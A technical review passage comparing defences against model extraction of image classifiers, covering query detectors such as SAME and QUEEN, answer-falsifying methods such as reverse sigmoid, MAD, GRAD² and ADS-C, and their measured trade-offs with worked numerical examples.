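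Neural networks are often confident about unfamiliar inputs too. To reduce this, Kariyappa and Qureshi trained the victim with outlier exposure, which adds a second term to the loss:

loss = H(true label, v) on training images + γ · H(uniform, v) on outliers.

Here v is the victim's confidence vector, H is the cross-entropy and γ sets the weight of the second term. The outliers are images from another public collection, and the uniform target gives every class the same probability, for example (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for three classes. The victim learns to give low-confidence predictions on the outliers, and the owner hopes it will do the same on an attacker's queries.

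Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence gives false answers to suspicious queries. They measured how much the whole defence reduced the accuracy of copied models, but didn't report how many attack queries the detector caught or how many legitimate ones it flagged. Lowering the detection threshold flags fewer legitimate queries but also gives the attacker more unaltered answers.

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi proposed an ensemble of diverse models. The owner trains several classifiers together, rewarding them for correct answers on the training images and for different answers on a set of outliers. All of them should then label a photograph of a dog "dog", but one might label a chair "wolf" and another "cat". A detector can use their disagreement to score how suspicious a query is. The method requires several models instead of one, and like outlier exposure it depends on outliers that resemble the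 attacker's inputs.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove that dependence in *SAME*. Their method uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild whole images from parts of them. Because the network is trained only on the victim's training images, it should rebuild similar images well and others badly. The squared difference between an input x and its reconstruction x̂ is the first part of the score.

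Reconstruction alone did not work against JBDA, whose images are slightly altered copies of real ones and are therefore easy to rebuild. So Xie and colleagues added an auxiliary model with the victim's architecture. It receives the reconstructed image and learns to reproduce the victim's answer to the original. If a small, carefully chosen alteration has shifted the victim's answer, the reconstruction may lose it, and the two models will disagree. The full score is

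S(x) = α · ‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α) · ‖v − a‖²,

where a is the auxiliary model's confidence vector and α sets the balance between the two parts. If v = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and a = (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), the second squared distance is 0.285. It would be zero if the models agreed.

Xie and colleagues compared the three methods on two victim models, one trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the other on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of honest queries each method flagged with its threshold set to catch 95% of the attacker's queries.

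| Victim and attacker's inputs | Outlier exposure | Ensemble | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: other handwritten digits | 43.6% | 64.2% | 1.3% |
| Digits: JBDA | 84.6% | 79.6% | 27.4% |
| Digits: generated without data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10: photographs from CIFAR-100 | 60.8% | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10: JBDA | 64.4% | 71.4% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10: generated without data | 44.3% | 49.7% | 12.5% |

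SAME matched or beat the others in every row. But for the CIFAR-10 victim, it had to flag 44% of honest queries to catch nearly all the photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. The paper reports the chance that a malicious query in this attack outscores an honest one as 92.53% in its text but 84.03% in its table.

The 1.3% in the first row may be less impressive than it looks. The attacker's images in that test were also handwritten digits, from a collection called EMNIST, so SAME was separating two sets of pictures of the same ten symbols. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* notes that benchmark collections often have recognisable quirks, and SAME may have detected those. If so, it might also flag an honest customer whose digits came from a different scanner. Xie and colleagues' test could not show whether this happens, because its honest queries came from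 the same collection as the victim's training data.

### Whether thieves' queries have to look unusual

All these detectors rely on roughly the same argument:

1. Thieves have little or no data like the victim's training data.
2. They must therefore send inputs that differ from it, or make new inputs by calculation.
3. Honest customers send ordinary inputs, so a detector can single out the thieves' queries without flagging many others.

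Kariyappa and Qureshi wrote that all existing attacks "invariably" used out-of-distribution inputs. This describes the two attacks they tested, in which the attacker had either a different public dataset or 150 seed images, but it is much less convincing as a prediction of what attackers will do. Someone who knows that a service identifies birds can download photographs of birds, which should look less suspicious than random pictures and produce a better copy of the model. Search engines and data vendors supply images for many fields. Even the retinal scans used to train the eye-disease classifier in several of these studies came from a public competition.

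Modern training sets weaken the argument further. Few subjects are unusual to a model trained on millions of images from across the internet, and an attacker can collect images from many of the same places. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* measured how detection changes with the breadth of the victim's task. Its filter was ResNet-101, a large network pretrained on ImageNet, with the last layer replaced by a logistic regression and trained to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The paper compared this filter with three existing out-of-distribution detectors, one of which used the top probability.

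The attacker in this test sent 10,000 other ImageNet photographs, and honest clients sent images from the victim's own test set. The last two columns use thresholds that flag 5% of honest queries.

| Victim's task | Filter: thief's queries caught | Filter: honest queries flagged | Top-probability test: caught | Best existing detector: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 types of road sign | 99% | 1% | 77% | 94% |
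| 5 stages of eye disease | 99% | 1% | 5% | 99% |
| 10 animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 96% | 4% | 33% | 91% |
| 200 bird species | 93% | 7% | 39% | 43% |
| 256 kinds of object | 63% | 44% | 13% | 13% |

Detection was nearly perfect for road signs and eye scans, which look nothing like typical ImageNet photographs. It failed for the model that classifies everyday objects, where the filter flagged 44% of honest queries and missed more than a third of the attacker's. The paper calls the filter unsuitable for deployment there. That model shares many classes with ImageNet, so many of the attacker's photographs showed things the model was built to recognise. The results were similar when the attacker used OpenImages, another public collection, so the filter had not simply learned the quirks of ImageNet.

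The top-probability test did no better than chance on the eye-disease model, flagging 5% of the attacker's queries and 5% of ordinary ones. This is probably because the model was confident about nearly every image, as was the eye-disease model that Orekondy and colleagues attacked.

Attackers whose images come from the same distribution as the victim's training data would be even harder to detect. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* argues that no out-of-distribution detector could then work, though it did not test this case. If honest clients and attackers draw images from the same distribution, any rule based on a single image flags both groups at the same rate, so a detector with 5% false alarms catches 5% of the attacker's queries. In the everyday-object results, the three existing detectors were already close to that limit, at 5% to 13%, even though the attacker's images only partly overlapped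 with the victim's.

A sequence test could in principle detect an unusual order in the images, but PRADA's failure to detect ActiveThief, which also sent natural samples, makes this less likely.

### False alarms when thieves are rare

The argument also depends on honest customers sending ordinary inputs. Most tests use held-out images from the victim's own dataset as the honest traffic, but real customers also send blurred pictures, images from unfamiliar cameras and subjects the service was never meant for. Juuti and colleagues also tested their detector on signs and digits from other datasets and on images of random noise. It handled those well but had trouble with the driving sequences.

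Because thieves are rare, a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still flag mostly honest accounts. Suppose that 1 account in 1,000 belongs to a thief, and that a detector catches 95% of thieves and flags 1% of honest accounts. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 95 of the 100 thieves and 999 of the 99,900 honest accounts, so a flagged account would have less than a 9% chance of belonging to a thief. For half of the flagged accounts to belong to thieves, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

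Xie and colleagues tested the SAME detector on traffic in which only 1% of the queries were malicious. With the threshold set to catch 90% of those, it flagged 3.05% of honest queries for the digit classifier and 46.62% for the CIFAR-10 one. In 10,000 queries, it would catch 90 malicious ones in each case, but would also flag about 300 honest ones for digits and 4,600 for CIFAR-10. The usual summary score, the chance that a malicious query outscores an honest one, hardly changed as the malicious share rose from 1% to 90%. Because this score does not depend on how common attackers are, it is a poor guide to how many customers a detector will wrongly flag.

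A defender can reduce these errors by pooling many weak judgements about each account. For example, the top-probability test on the bird classifier flags 5% of honest queries and 39% of a thief's. If one flagged query were enough to treat an account as a thief's, over 99% of honest customers would be misjudged within 100 queries. If the rule instead required 20 flags in 100 queries, an honest customer would average 5 and reach 20 about one time in ten million, while a thief would average 39 and almost always reach 20.

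That calculation assumes that every honest query has the same independent chance of an alarm. In reality, a customer whose camera produces unusual images may trigger the test on most of their queries. That customer will look like an attacker however many queries the defender pools. An attacker can also evade the test by spreading queries across many accounts, so that the defender has only a few to pool from each. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* considers charging every customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries, which would make extra accounts expensive but would also exclude honest customers who can't afford it.

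### A theoretical limit on watching queries

A result from cryptography suggests that better detectors can't solve the problem in general. It concerns defences that monitor a client's queries and decide whether to keep serving that client, with the aim of letting honest clients through and stopping anyone who is learning the model. No efficient defence of this kind can guarantee both, even for some fairly simple models called decision trees, provided that learning parity with noise is hard enough. That problem involves recovering a hidden string of bits from many sums of those bits, when some of the sums are wrong.

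In the proof, an attacker hides each informative query behind a mask that looks random. To tell the masked queries from random ones, the defender would have to solve the parity problem. The attacker chose the masks, so it can work out what the answers reveal. In a stronger version, the attacker also has some genuine random examples, which it can use to detect altered answers and then stop.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee against extraction based only on observing queries, but it doesn't give attackers a practical way to copy an image classifier undetected. The masked queries look like random strings of bits, which would be conspicuous among photographs. The theorem also relies on an unproven assumption about computational hardness, and it describes what happens as problems grow large, not how hard any particular model is to copy. Owners may therefore still gain something by limiting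 queries, charging more for them, or falsifying answers in ways the attacker can't check.

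## How falsified answers can spoil a copy

A falsified answer is a confidence vector that the defender has changed to harm any model trained on it. In the earlier example, the victim's honest vector for a photograph of a wolf was v = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The defender returns a different vector w, which changes the copy's training step. The main design question is how to choose w.

Rounding, random noise and returning only the top label also make answers less useful to an attacker, but none of them is designed to disrupt the copy's training. A rounded vector is still close to the original, and the top label is still the victim model's real prediction. Random noise has no particular direction, so many of the errors cancel over thousands of queries, and noise large enough to do much damage also harms customers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Caliber* that when a service adds Gaussian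 noise to its logits, its agreement with the original model falls steadily as the noise grows. Their method lets an owner choose how much agreement to give up and then calculates the noise level, with an average error of about 1%. This makes the loss of agreement predictable, but it doesn't target the noise at the copy's training.

### The conflict with honest customers

If the defender can't tell customers from attackers, both receive the same vector for the same photograph. Several of the defences below therefore falsify every answer, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. But as *D-ADD* points out, the falsification has to be weak enough for honest users to tolerate, which limits the harm to the copy.

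Most designs compromise by keeping the top label, by limiting the total change to the vector, or both. The usual measure of total change is the L1 distance,

Σ |wₖ − vₖ| ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit the owner chooses. Moving 0.1 of probability from dog to cat changes two entries by 0.1 each, which gives a distance of 0.2. The largest possible distance is 2.

A limit near 1 allows a large distortion. If the victim's original answer is (1, 0, 0), a limit of 0.98 permits (0.51, 0.49, 0). The top label is still wolf, so measured accuracy doesn't change, but a customer who uses the probabilities would conclude that the animal is about as likely to be a dog. Kariyappa and Qureshi distinguish defences that preserve every top label from those that may change some, provided the service's accuracy stays above a set level.

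### Reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, began by imagining a copy that already matched the victim perfectly. They asked which change to the answers would raise its loss the most while keeping the top label. The solution was to push the highest probability down and the lowest ones up. Their formula, the reverse sigmoid, does this without erasing the original values completely:

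wₖ = α · [vₖ − β · (σ(γ · σ⁻¹(vₖ)) − ½)].

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid and σ⁻¹ its inverse. The owner chooses β, which sets the strength, and γ, which sets the shape of the curve. α rescales the results to sum to 1.

With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the wolf vector (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) becomes (0.57, 0.26, 0.17). A far more confident answer, (0.99, 0.009, 0.001), becomes (0.59, 0.18, 0.23). The two top probabilities are now almost the same, and in the second vector the class that was least likely now ranks second. An attacker who sees a top probability of 0.58 can't easily tell whether the original was closer to 0.70 or 0.99.

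Lee and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who sent 19,200 queries. The copy's agreement with the victim fell from 82% to 40% on CIFAR-10 and from 93% to 68% on handwritten digits. Random noise that kept the classes in the same order had a much less predictable effect, reducing agreement to 46% on CIFAR-10 but leaving it at 95% on pictures of clothing.

The method was designed to preserve top labels, but the approximation in the formula sometimes changes them. On CIFAR-10, the protected model gave the same top label as the original on 85% of inputs, though its accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%.

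Lee and colleagues, however, obtained a CIFAR-10 copy with 78% agreement by training on top labels alone. This took 19,200 queries, whereas an attacker with unaltered vectors needed 4,800 for the same result. The defence had therefore quadrupled the number of queries needed but had not prevented copying. Lee and colleagues regarded this as the most that any label-preserving defence could achieve, and they aimed to leave the attacker with no better option than training on the labels.

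### Turning the copy's training step

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, aimed directly at the gradient. Their method is called maximising angular deviation, or MAD. Let G be the table of slopes that records how each log pₖ, the logarithm of the copy's probability for class k, changes with each of the copy's weights. The training step then points along Gᵀv for an honest answer and along Gᵀw for a falsified one. MAD looks for the w that

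maximises ‖ Gᵀw / ‖Gᵀw‖ − Gᵀv / ‖Gᵀv‖ ‖²

within the limit Σ |wₖ − vₖ| ≤ ε. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the angle between the two steps, and the maximum possible value corresponds to steps in opposite directions. A variant called MAD-argmax also requires w to keep the victim's top label.

Exact maximisation is difficult, so Orekondy and colleagues approximated it. For each class, the defender measures how far the step would turn if the answer put all the probability on that class. The defender then blends the vector that turns the step furthest with the model's original answer until the change reaches ε.

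For the wolf photograph, suppose the copy's current answer is p = (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) and its three logits are its only weights. The step is then w − p, which is (0.30, −0.15, −0.15) for the honest answer.

| All probability on | Resulting step | Angle from the honest step |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | (0.60, −0.40, −0.20) | 11° |
| Dog | (−0.40, 0.60, −0.20) | 131° |
| Cat | (−0.40, −0.40, 0.80) | 120° |

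Dog gives the widest angle. With ε = 0.5, the blend is two parts honest answer to one part dog, or w = (0.467, 0.500, 0.033). The copy's step becomes (0.067, 0.100, −0.167), which is 67° away from the honest one. After a step of size 1, the copy's loss against the honest answer falls from 0.951 to 0.926, less than a quarter of the drop to 0.841 that an honest answer would have produced.

This answer would also mislead a customer, because the top label is now dog. MAD-argmax searches only vectors in which wolf has the highest probability or ties for it. Of these, the uniform vector (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) gives the widest angle, and blending it in produces (0.450, 0.307, 0.243). This blend turns the step by 58°, and the customer still sees wolf. However, the angle describes only one training step. An attacker trains until the copy fits the answers, and a copy that learned to reproduce this vector exactly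 would also answer wolf.

In tests with 50,000 queries from the Knockoff Nets attack, MAD reduced the accuracy of a copied digit classifier from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the victim model lost less than one percentage point. For a bird classifier, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the victim's fell by two points. Random noise reduced the victim's accuracy far more for the same drop in the copy's accuracy, so the direction in which MAD shifted the answers mattered.

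These results required large changes to the probabilities. For CIFAR-10, Orekondy and colleagues treated limits of 0.95 to 0.99 as reasonable, close to the change in the (0.51, 0.49, 0) example above, because the victim kept most of its accuracy. Even when they gave the defender the copy's exact weights, MAD turned the steps by only 25° on average at a limit of about 1. The average passed 90°, the point at which a step begins to undo learning, only when they raised the limit to 2, which made the answers useless to customers. So at tolerable settings MAD slows the copy's training but doesn't reverse it. QUEEN's gradient reversal tries to reverse it, but not for every user.

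Attackers can also discard MAD's probabilities and train on the labels. This raised the copy's accuracy against MAD-argmax, up to the level it reached with no defence. Accuracy stayed nine points below the undefended level against plain MAD on CIFAR-10, presumably because some of the labels were wrong.

### Pushing every step the same way

MAD is slow because it needs a separate pass through a network for every class. On a 256-class model, it raised the average time per answer from 5 milliseconds to 816. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, identified another weakness, which is that the pushes on different images may point in opposite directions and cancel. Their method, gradient redirection, chooses a target direction z and looks for the w that

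maximises (Gᵀw) · z, subject to Σ |wₖ − vₖ| ≤ ε.

The defender can solve this exactly with little computation. Each class has a value, (Gz)ₖ, which measures how far training towards that class would move the copy's weights along z. The defender adds ε/2 of probability to the class with the highest value and takes it from the classes with the lowest. If the values are 0.1 for wolf, −0.2 for dog and 0.4 for cat, and ε is 0.2, the defender moves 0.1 from dog to cat, and the answer becomes (0.70, 0.15, 0.15).

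Mazeika and colleagues set z to a list of ones, so every answer pushes all the copy's weights upwards. The pushes add up because their direction is the same for every image, though the direction itself isn't especially harmful. This worked better than MAD's method, which pushes each step away from the direction the unaltered answer would have given.

They compared their full defence, GRAD², with earlier ones on a CIFAR-10 victim that was 94% accurate. The attacker sent 183,763 ImageNet photographs of similar subjects, and without a defence the copy's error rate was 9%. The table shows the copy's error under two kinds of budget, one allowing the victim to lose one point of accuracy and the other limiting the average L1 distance. Adaptive misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, blends the answers to suspicious queries with those of a network trained to be wrong.

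| Defence | Victim loses 1 point of accuracy | L1 distance 0.1 | L1 distance 0.2 | L1 distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong class | 9.8% | 9.0% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Reverse sigmoid | – | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 10.4% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 12.1% |
| MAD | 12.6% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| GRAD² | 16.4% | 9.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% |

Reverse sigmoid has no figure in the first column because it required an L1 distance above 1, which Mazeika and colleagues considered unusable.

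GRAD² did best in every column, but a copy with an error rate of 16.4% is still right about five times in six. When the average change was 0.1, no method raised the error by more than half a point. Small changes to the answers, even carefully chosen ones, apparently do very little harm to a copy that has this many good images to learn from. On the bird classifier, however, adaptive misinformation harmed the copy more than GRAD² did when the victim was allowed to lose two or five points of accuracy.

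### Whether the stand-in resembles the copy

MAD and GRAD² both calculate G on a stand-in for the copy, so they work only if falsified answers designed for the stand-in also move the real copy in roughly the intended direction.

Orekondy and colleagues used a network with random, untrained weights, which had protected the victim better than partly trained ones. They suspected that a network with a high loss gives more useful gradients. Mazeika and colleagues tested the match more directly by training real copies and measuring at each stage how much the falsified answers turned the copies' steps towards z. Pushes designed on random stand-ins transferred very poorly. Those designed on stand-ins trained on the victim's training data transferred better, and those designed on stand-ins trained on the attacker's own queries transferred best. Pushes that transferred better also made the copies worse.

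Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the papers may disagree because Orekondy and colleagues trained their stand-ins on the victim's data rather than on the attacker's queries. Orekondy and colleagues found that answers designed on a random stand-in turned real copies' steps by 35° to 38° on average at a limit of 1. But almost any large change to an answer turns the step somewhat, so this is weak evidence that the stand-in resembled the copy. MAD also did more damage than pushing answers towards a randomly chosen class. This is better evidence, and it suggests that even an untrained network provides some useful information.

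The stand-in doesn't need the same architecture as the copy. GRAD² was almost as effective when the attacker switched to another common design, VGG-16. A bigger practical difficulty is that the defender needs the attacker's queries to train the stand-in. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that these all arrived in one batch before the defender answered any. A real service has to answer the first query before it sees the second, and doesn't know which queries come from a thief. *BODAME* (2021), which prepares a defence in advance instead of optimising each answer separately, reports that its stand-in still worked against copies trained on new queries. But a defender also has to anticipate attackers who choose very different kinds of images.

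### Information limits, backdoors and ensembles

Some defences don't try to steer individual training steps. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) took an information-theoretic approach in ModelGuard, one of the defences in the survey by Zhao and colleagues. In general, an approach of this kind tries to

minimise I(v; w), subject to a limit on the distance between v and w,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the returned vector reveals about the honest one. If many different honest vectors lead to the same w, even an attacker who knows the defence can't tell which one the victim computed. The reverse sigmoid creates a little of this ambiguity, but an information-theoretic defence makes it the objective.

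*HoneypotNet* (2025) uses the answers to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Backdoor attacks usually tamper with training images, but here the attacker supplies the images, so the defender can change only the answers. The defender trains a shadow model that simulates the extraction, and uses it to find answers that would teach a copy the hidden behaviour. The design targets attackers who select existing images, as in Knockoff Nets, not those who generate their own.

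Mazeika and colleagues had already shown that falsified answers can implant a specific behaviour, by steering copies towards a chosen class on a secret image that the thief had never sent. In that experiment the defender had full access to the copy's weights, whereas HoneypotNet has to rely on its shadow model. If the thief's copy learns differently from the shadow model, it may not learn the backdoor. Like a watermark, a backdoor is useless as proof if the thief keeps the copy private.

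*MISLEADER* (2025) replaces the victim with an ensemble. The owner distils the victim into several models and serves the average of their answers, to every user alike. The training objective combines two aims, roughly

minimise: mismatch with the victim − μ · error of a simulated copy,

where μ sets how much the owner cares about resisting extraction. Because the resistance is part of the models, the owner doesn't need a detector and doesn't have to assume that thieves send unusual images. However, honest users receive the ensemble's answers and not the victim's, and the owner still has to simulate an attacker whose methods may differ from the real one's. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a honeypot for language models, groups such ensembles with other output-altering defences and notes that all of them become less useful to honest customers as the protection gets stronger.

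### Keeping every top label

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, adapted a defence for language models to classifiers. Their defender trains a stand-in and makes two altered versions of it, by moving its weights a small distance h in the direction that makes it a worse imitation of the victim, and the same distance the other way. For each class, the defender compares the probabilities p⁺ from the worse version with p⁻ from the better one:

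Δₖ = (log pₖ⁺ − log pₖ⁻) / 2h.

A positive Δₖ means that training towards class k would make the stand-in worse. The service then returns

w = softmax(log v + λΔ),

where λ is the strength of the falsification.

When Ullah and Khojasteh used the same λ for every query, the victim lost more accuracy than the copy. On CIFAR-100, a λ of 0.5 lowered the victim's accuracy by 12.2 points and the copy's by only 5.9. Most of the victim's loss came from photographs on which two classes were nearly tied, since even a weak push changes the top label there. ADS-C therefore calculates, for each query, the largest λ that keeps the top label ahead by a small margin, up to a fixed maximum.

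For the wolf photograph, suppose Δ = (0, 2, 4). The log-probabilities of wolf and dog differ by 1.03, and each unit of λ reduces this gap by 2. If the gap must stay at least 0.05, λ can be at most 0.49. At λ = 0.49, the answer becomes (0.407, 0.387, 0.206), with wolf still just ahead of dog.

The method never changes a top label, so the victim's measured accuracy stays the same. The attacker in the tests had 50,000 images from the victim's training set and tried both the returned vectors and the labels alone.

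| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's accuracy | 92.70% | 71.23% |
| Copy trained on honest vectors | 81.44% | 47.34% |
| Copy trained on ADS-C's vectors | 51.80% | 29.95% |
| Copy trained on top labels only | 81.55% | 47.01% |

The falsified vectors are much worse training material than the labels. But an attacker who knows this can train on the labels alone and get a copy about as good as if there were no defence. These victim models were so confident, with a median top probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, that even their true probabilities added almost nothing to the labels. ADS-C therefore mainly protects against attackers who don't think to discard the probabilities.

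To harm a copy trained on labels, the owner has to return some wrong labels. Ullah and Khojasteh tested the effect by lifting the limit on λ for a random 10% of inputs. On CIFAR-100, the label-trained copy's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 38.5%, while the victim's fell by 6.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 73.1%, and the victim's fell by 7.9 points. An owner who treats all users alike therefore loses nearly as much accuracy as the thief does. The trade-off is much better if the owner can direct most of the wrong labels at thieves, so some defences use a user's earlier queries to decide how far to falsify an answer.

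## How QUEEN measures what a user's queries have revealed

For each user, QUEEN keeps a score for each class that estimates how much of the class the victim model's unaltered outputs have revealed. The score rises fastest when the inputs are typical, on the premise that typical inputs are the most useful for training a copy. The out-of-distribution detectors described earlier look for unusual inputs instead.

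### The premise that typical inputs teach most

QUEEN's measure is based on features, the victim model's internal numerical representations of its inputs just before the final classification layers. Chen and colleagues plotted the features of the MNIST digits and found that each digit formed its own cluster. The test images fell into the same clusters, and those the victim misclassified lay far from the centres. From this, Chen and colleagues inferred that the images nearest a centre represent their class best.

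To check this, they ranked the training images of each class by how far their features were from the class's centre and divided them into quartiles. They trained a classifier on 500 images per class from one quartile, 5,000 in all, and repeated this five times for each quartile. Classifiers trained on the outermost images were much less accurate on the test set than those trained on the innermost.

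The experiment supports the premise only for one easy dataset and a small training set. The classifiers also learned from images in the victim's own training data, whereas an attacker learns from the victim's answers to other images. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that easy examples are more useful when data is scarce, because a model can learn the rough shape of each class from them. With plentiful data, the model has already learned that shape, and hard examples near the boundaries add more. They derived this for a simple linear classifier and saw the same change when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

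Newer theory also supports this. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) studies linear models trained on random data with N input dimensions. When the examples far outnumber the dimensions, the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest. When examples are scarce, keeping some of the easiest can be best, provided the ranking by difficulty is accurate.

Neither work used QUEEN's measure, since Sorscher and colleagues ranked examples by how close they were to a boundary or by how badly briefly trained networks predicted them. But the misclassified digits far from the centres suggest that distance and difficulty are related. The premise may therefore hold for an attacker with 5,000 answers and fail for one with 50,000, the number Chen and colleagues allowed their main attacker. An attacker who uses active learning also queries images that confuse the copy, and those probably tend to lie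 away from the centres.

### From features to a disc

Before the service opens, the owner runs every training image through the victim model and stores the resulting features. A feature may contain hundreds of numbers, and Chen and colleagues considered volumes in that many dimensions impractical to compute. Volume ratios would also be useless as a score. A circle with one-twentieth of another's radius has 1/400 of its area, but for balls in 512 dimensions the volume ratio is about 10⁻⁶⁶⁶, so no realistic number of queries would cover a noticeable part of a class.

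The owner therefore trains a small mapping network, with four fully connected layers, that turns each feature into a point on a plane. It learns with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls points of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. For a training image i with point zᵢ, the loss is

−log [ average of exp(zᵢ · zₒ / γ) over images o of the same class ÷ sum of exp(zᵢ · zₐ / γ) over all other images a in the batch ].

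The dot product zᵢ · zₒ is large when both points lie far from the origin in the same direction. The loss divides each dot product by γ, so a smaller γ makes the differences between them count more. Suppose a batch contains a wolf at (1, 0), another wolf at (0.8, 0.6) and a dog at (0, 1), with γ = 0.5. The first wolf's dot products with the other two points are 0.8 and 0, so its loss is −log[e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^0)], or 0.18. If training moves the dog to (−1, 0), the loss falls to 0.03.

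The owner then averages the points in each class to find its centre, and computes d, their average distance from that centre. The disc of radius d around the centre is the class's sensitive region. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training the mapping network took just over a minute, and computing the centres and distances took less than two seconds.

According to the QUEEN paper, the mapping preserves the relative positions of the features, but the loss doesn't require this. The loss depends only on which images share a class, so it can be low even if the network maps an atypical wolf to the centre and a typical one to the edge. The MNIST experiment used centres defined in the original feature space, so its result doesn't directly show that distance on the plane measures how much an attacker learns from an answer.

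The disc also leaves out many ordinary inputs, and QUEEN alters the answer to every query that falls outside it. If a class's points were scattered around its centre in a round bell-curve pattern, 46% of them would lie outside the disc.

### Scoring one query

When a query arrives, QUEEN extracts its feature, maps it to the plane and measures its distance from the centre of the class that the victim predicts. The single query sensitivity, or SQS, is

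SQS = ½ erfc((distance − d) / d).

The complementary error function, erfc, falls smoothly from 2 to 0 as its argument rises, and equals 1 at zero. With d = 0.1, the scores are:

| Distance from the centre | SQS | SQS² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 (edge of the disc) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

SQS is best understood as a smooth weight that favours central queries, although Chen and colleagues call it the probability that a query is more representative than another. The formula gives the chance that a randomly drawn distance is larger than the query's, if distances follow a bell curve with mean d and standard deviation 0.71d. That curve puts 8% of its probability on negative distances, which can't occur, so even a query at the exact centre scores only 0.92. Chen and colleagues didn't fit the curve to measured distances, or test whether an answer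 with twice the SQS helps a copy twice as much.

### Adding up a class

The cumulative query sensitivity, or CQS, estimates how much of the disc a user's queries have covered. QUEEN draws a small circle around each recorded query, with radius SQS × r, where r is a setting the owner chooses. It adds up the circles' areas and divides by the area of the disc. The factors of π cancel, which leaves

CQS = (r² / d²) × sum of SQS² over the recorded queries.

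QUEEN records a query only if it falls inside the disc and lies at least a distance r from every query already recorded for that user and class. Without this overlap rule, a user who sent the same photograph 300 times could appear to have explored the whole class.

In their main tests, Chen and colleagues set r = 0.005 and the threshold T = 0.2. They don't give the values of d, but if d = 0.1, the factor r²/d² is 0.0025. A query at the centre then adds 0.0021 to the CQS, and one at the edge adds 0.0006. The class would reach the threshold after about 95 recorded queries if each added as much as one at the centre, and after about 320 if they all lay at the edge. The overlap rule prevents an attacker from placing 95 queries at the centre, so the true minimum is slightly over 100. If the queries were spread evenly over the disc, the class would reach the threshold after about 173.

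CQS is a rough estimate of the share covered. Two recorded queries can lie just over r apart, while the circles around them can have radii of up to 0.92r. When the circles overlap, QUEEN counts the shared area twice, so the total can in principle exceed 1.

The result also depends heavily on r. Chen and colleagues varied r while keeping T at 0.2, and the table shows what their values would mean if d were 0.1.

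| r | Recorded queries needed to reach T | Share of the disc within r of one query at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 2,400 to 8,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.005 | 95 to 320 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 24 to 80 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 1 to 4 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100% |

The QUEEN paper describes r = 0.05 as giving the best balance between protection and accuracy. At that setting, if d is near 0.1, a user would reach the threshold for a class after at most four recorded queries. The paper reports that QUEEN reversed fewer answers at r = 0.1 because each recorded query had more neighbours. The last row of the table would explain this, since a single central query would make every later query in the disc count as a repeat.

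QUEEN scores each class separately, so a researcher who studies only wolves can fill the wolf disc as quickly as an attacker can, and the method never lowers the score afterwards. This fits poorly with one of Chen and colleagues' reasons for measuring coverage, which is that attackers' queries tend to spread over all of a model's classes, more broadly than normal queries. They also report no CQS measurements for honest customers, so their tests don't show how far apart honest customers' and attackers' scores would be.

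Because QUEEN scores each class separately, an attacker can also collect more honest answers from a model with more classes. At 173 recorded honest answers per class, one account can get about 1,730 from a ten-class victim model before every class reaches the threshold. With 256 classes and the same d, the total would be about 44,000, most of a 50,000-query budget.

### The four outcomes

After these measurements, QUEEN returns one of three kinds of answer. Feature perturbation changes the probabilities but keeps the top label. Gradient reversal returns a vector meant to move the copy's training step in the wrong direction. If QUEEN applies neither, the user gets the victim model's unmodified vector.

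| Condition | Position of the query | Within r of a recorded query? | CQS | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outside the disc | Not checked | Not checked | Feature perturbation |
| B | Inside | No | Above T | Gradient reversal |
| C | Inside | No | Below T | Honest, and QUEEN records the query |
| D | Inside | Yes | Not needed | Honest |

In both the preprint and the accepted version, the printed list of conditions applies B to a query that overlaps with an earlier one, which would make B a special case of D with the opposite answer. The table instead follows the workflow diagram and the description of gradient reversal, both of which show that QUEEN reverses only new, non-overlapping queries.

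Suppose a user's CQS for wolves is 0.1990, with d, r and T as before. The user sends a wolf photograph whose point is 0.04 from the centre and far from any recorded query. It gets an honest answer and raises the CQS to 0.2006. The second photograph's point is 0.06 from the centre, in an unexplored part of the disc, so QUEEN reverses its answer. The third is 0.003 from the first and gets an honest answer. The fourth is 0.13 from the centre, outside the disc, and gets a perturbed answer. A typical photograph of a dog would still get an honest answer, because dogs have their own score.

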